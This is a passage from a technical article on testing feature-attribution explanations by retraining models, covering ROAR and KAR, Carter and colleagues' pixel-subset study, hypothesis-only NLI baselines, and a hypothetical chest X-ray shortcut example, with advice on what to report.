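The other test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The researchers fitted a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Observational SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes the model did not use. This is useful to a biologist choosing genes for further experiments, who has no special interest in which ones this model used.

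*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) makes the same distinction for debugging, where the interventional version can show whether a model depends on body mass index or weight. ROAR tends to give better scores to attributions that are true to the data, as in the earlier split-credit example.

### Training on a twentieth of each image

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used retraining to study image datasets. They wanted to know whether tiny sets of pixels that look meaningless to people could be enough to classify an image. For CIFAR-10, the procedure was as follows:

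1. Take an image and a trained network. Mask the pixel whose loss does least damage to the network's confidence in its predicted class, and repeat until every pixel is masked.
2. Restore the 5% of pixels that lasted longest, about 51 out of 1,024, and leave the rest at the average value.
3. Do this for every training and test image, and train new networks on the results with the true labels.

The ImageNet experiment kept 10% of the pixels and used a faster approximation. The table gives the accuracies of the original and new networks in per cent.

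| Network and data | Full images | Selected pixels, original network | Selected pixels, new network | Random pixels, original network | Random pixels, new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.52 | 92.48 | 92.49 | 9.98 | 50.25 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.17 | 94.76 | 94.96 | 10.08 | 51.27 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.69 | 93.27 | 92.60 | 10.02 | 53.66 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.21 | 73.87 | 71.37 | 0.75 | 64.53 |
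| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.13 | 45.14 | 65.71 | 0.28 | 55.70 |

Four people classified a sample of the CIFAR-10 images that kept only 5% of their pixels, and on average they were right only 19.2% of the time. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns that hold in both the training and test images and that networks can exploit.

The selection complicates this conclusion, because a trained network chose the pixels to preserve its own prediction. New networks of one type also learned from pixels that another type had selected:

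| Network that selected the pixels | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
| ResNet18 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| VGG16 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |

The new networks' accuracy depends mainly on which network selected the pixels. ResNet20 reaches 92.52% on full images but 94.88% on the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 selected. ResNet18 drops from 95.17% on full images to 92.53% on the pixels that ResNet20 selected. We would expect this if the selection passed on the selecting network's prediction, whether through the pixels' positions, their colours or both. Training on the positions alone, as Rong and colleagues did with attribution masks, would help to separate the effects of position and colour.

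The results with random pixels are safer evidence about the dataset, since random selection cannot reveal the label. A random 5% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image is enough for at least 50% accuracy, five times the rate of guessing. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reaches 64.53% with a random 10% of the pixels, only about seven points less than with the selected 10%.

Retraining tests do not show that other networks use the selected pixels. Carter and colleagues took the pixels that one ResNet18 had selected and tested a second ResNet18, trained on the same full images, on those pixels alone. The second network classified only 25.8% of the masked images correctly, although new networks trained on the selected pixels reached almost 95%. Some of the difference may come from distribution shift, since the second network had never seen masked images.

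### Predicting the answer from half the question

Natural language inference is the task of classifying whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to answer. Yet in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) trained a classifier on only the hypotheses in SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, and it reached 70.10% accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached 88.28% with both sentences.

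This is a partial-input baseline, which works like KAR with a fixed rule for what to keep. The experimenter removes the premise from every example, so the removal cannot reveal the label. The 70% therefore shows that the hypotheses contain clues to the label. Crowdworkers wrote each hypothesis to fit an assigned label, and tended to use particular words for particular labels.

Feng and colleagues showed that a low score on part of the input doesn't prove that a dataset is free of easy clues. They built a dataset with six code words, adding one to each premise and one to each hypothesis. Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so a model trained on only one of the sentences learns nothing about the label from it. The pair of code words identifies the label exactly, so a model trained on both sentences can get every answer right without understanding them.

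Feng and colleagues found a milder case in SNLI itself. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy from 70.10% to 74.6%, a net gain equal to 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. In one example, adding "camera" was enough for the model to predict that "The young boy is crying" contradicts the premise. They regard such a word as useless to a human reader, though someone might guess that children usually smile for cameras.

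A high score leaves open whether a model trained on both sentences ignores the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this without retraining. Their RoBERTa-based full-input model had 91% accuracy on SNLI, and their partial-input model had 70%. They chose 300 SNLI examples that either the partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, then rewrote each premise so that the right answer changed, keeping the hypothesis the same.

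One premise describes a little girl walking an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the new premise, she is sitting on the ox in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer to both versions and get at least one wrong.

The table shows the full-input model's accuracy on the rewritten examples, in per cent, with 50 examples for each change.

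| Original answer | New answer: implied | New answer: neither | New answer: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied | | 76 | 76 |
| Neither | 42 | | 78 |
| Contradicted | 90 | 78 | |

Accuracy averaged about 73%. Srikanth and Rudinger describe it as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when the answer changed from "neither" to "implied". On 300 examples from a related task, where a model judges whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, accuracy was about 75%.

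The model clearly uses the premise in most of these examples. It may still use clues in the hypothesis, and Srikanth and Rudinger attribute some of its confident mistakes to those clues. They conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a full model might ignore the rest of the input, but doesn't prove that it does. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) makes the same distinction, treating the baseline's accuracy as evidence about the dataset and using edited inputs to study the full model.

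### Which claims follow from a retraining result

The table applies this distinction to claims people commonly make after retraining. "Falls" means the best model on the altered data is less accurate than the original model was on intact data.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The feature can be dropped. | Supported if accuracy holds | The retrained model does the task without it, at least on similar data. |
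| The subset is predictive. | Supported if accuracy beats guessing and the selection cannot reveal the label | The new model has no other source of label information. |
| The original model used something that was removed. | Supported if accuracy falls under ROAR | If what remains were enough to reproduce the original outputs, accuracy would hold. |
| The explanation missed something the model used. | Supported if accuracy falls under KAR | The kept features are not enough to reproduce the original outputs. |
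| The original model ignores the feature. | Not supported | A new model can replace the feature with another one. |
| Method P explains the model better than method Q. | Not supported by retraining alone | The size of the fall also depends on substitutes, mask shape and mask leakage. |

A hypothetical example shows why the last two conclusions matter. A model classifies chest X-rays, half of which show pneumonia. One hospital treats most of the severe cases and prints a tag in the corner of its images, so the tag appears on 90% of the images with pneumonia and 10% of those without. Signs in the lungs predict the correct label 95% of the time, and their errors are independent of the tag's. The deployed model relies only on the tag.

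| Accuracy, per cent | Deployed model | New model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Intact images | 90 | 95 |
| Tag removed | 50 | 95 |
| Lungs removed | 90 | 90 |

The hospital can drop the tag, since a new model trained without it is 95% accurate. Training on the lungs alone gives the same accuracy, so the lungs are predictive. Neither result shows that the deployed model ignores the tag. In fact, when the tag is removed, the deployed model calls every patient healthy and is right only half the time. Distribution shift is unlikely to explain this, because half of the ordinary images have no tag.

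Suppose method P correctly highlights the tag and method Q wrongly highlights the lungs. Q scores better on ROAR, because removing the lungs lowers retrained accuracy to 90%, while removing the tag leaves it at 95%. Q also scores better on KAR, because a model trained on the lungs is more accurate than one trained on the tag. P scores better only in the deletion test on the deployed model.

Accuracy never falls below the deployed model's 90% in either retraining test, so neither test can show that Q missed the tag or that the deployed model used it. An experimenter who measured the fall from 95%, the accuracy of a new model on intact images, would wrongly conclude that the deployed model used the lungs.

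Whether the tag can be dropped also depends on the measure. A model that combines the tag with the lungs is no more accurate than one that uses the lungs alone, but it can give better probabilities. Without the tag, the best possible cross-entropy rises from about 0.17 to 0.29 bits per image. The hospital may accept that increase, since the tag is not a feature of the patient's lungs and its link with pneumonia might not hold elsewhere. If the tag appeared on a random half of the images at another hospital, the deployed model would be right 50% of the time, while the model trained without the tag could still reach 95%.

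### What to report

A retraining result should come from several training runs and be reported with the variation between them. Repeating the training on the same data does not show how much the result depends on which examples were collected. Ewald and colleagues contrast the confidence intervals of Lei and colleagues, which apply to a model fitted to one training set, with those of Williamson and colleagues, who use cross-validation to cover training sets of a given size. Ewald and colleagues also advise measuring importance on data that the model has not seen, since pure noise features can look important on the training data.

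The comparison should include model-blind masks that match the attribution masks in area and shape, such as random patches with the same total variation. Another control is to swap the attribution masks between images at random. These masks are not model-blind, but their shapes match exactly, and swapping them breaks the link between each mask and its image's label. If swapping the masks sharply lowers accuracy under KAR, the method's original score depended on matching each mask to its own image, either because of the pixels the mask kept or because of mask leakage.

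Experimenters should remove features both from the highest score down and from the lowest up, because mask leakage and negative scores can affect the two results differently. For methods with signed scores, a ranking by magnitude is also useful.

Finally, studies should report the original model's accuracy on the altered data alongside the retrained model's. Comparing the two can reveal failures of training as well as differences in reliance. In the pixel-subset study, the original Inception v3 was 73.87% accurate on the selected tenth of each ImageNet image's pixels, but new networks trained on those pixels averaged 71.37%. The new networks could in principle have learned the original weights, so training must have left them at least 2.5 points below the best achievable accuracy. The original ResNet-50 was only 45.14% accurate on its selected pixels, while the new networks reached 65.71%.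 Anyone who saw only the higher figure would greatly overestimate how well the original network could classify the images from those pixels.
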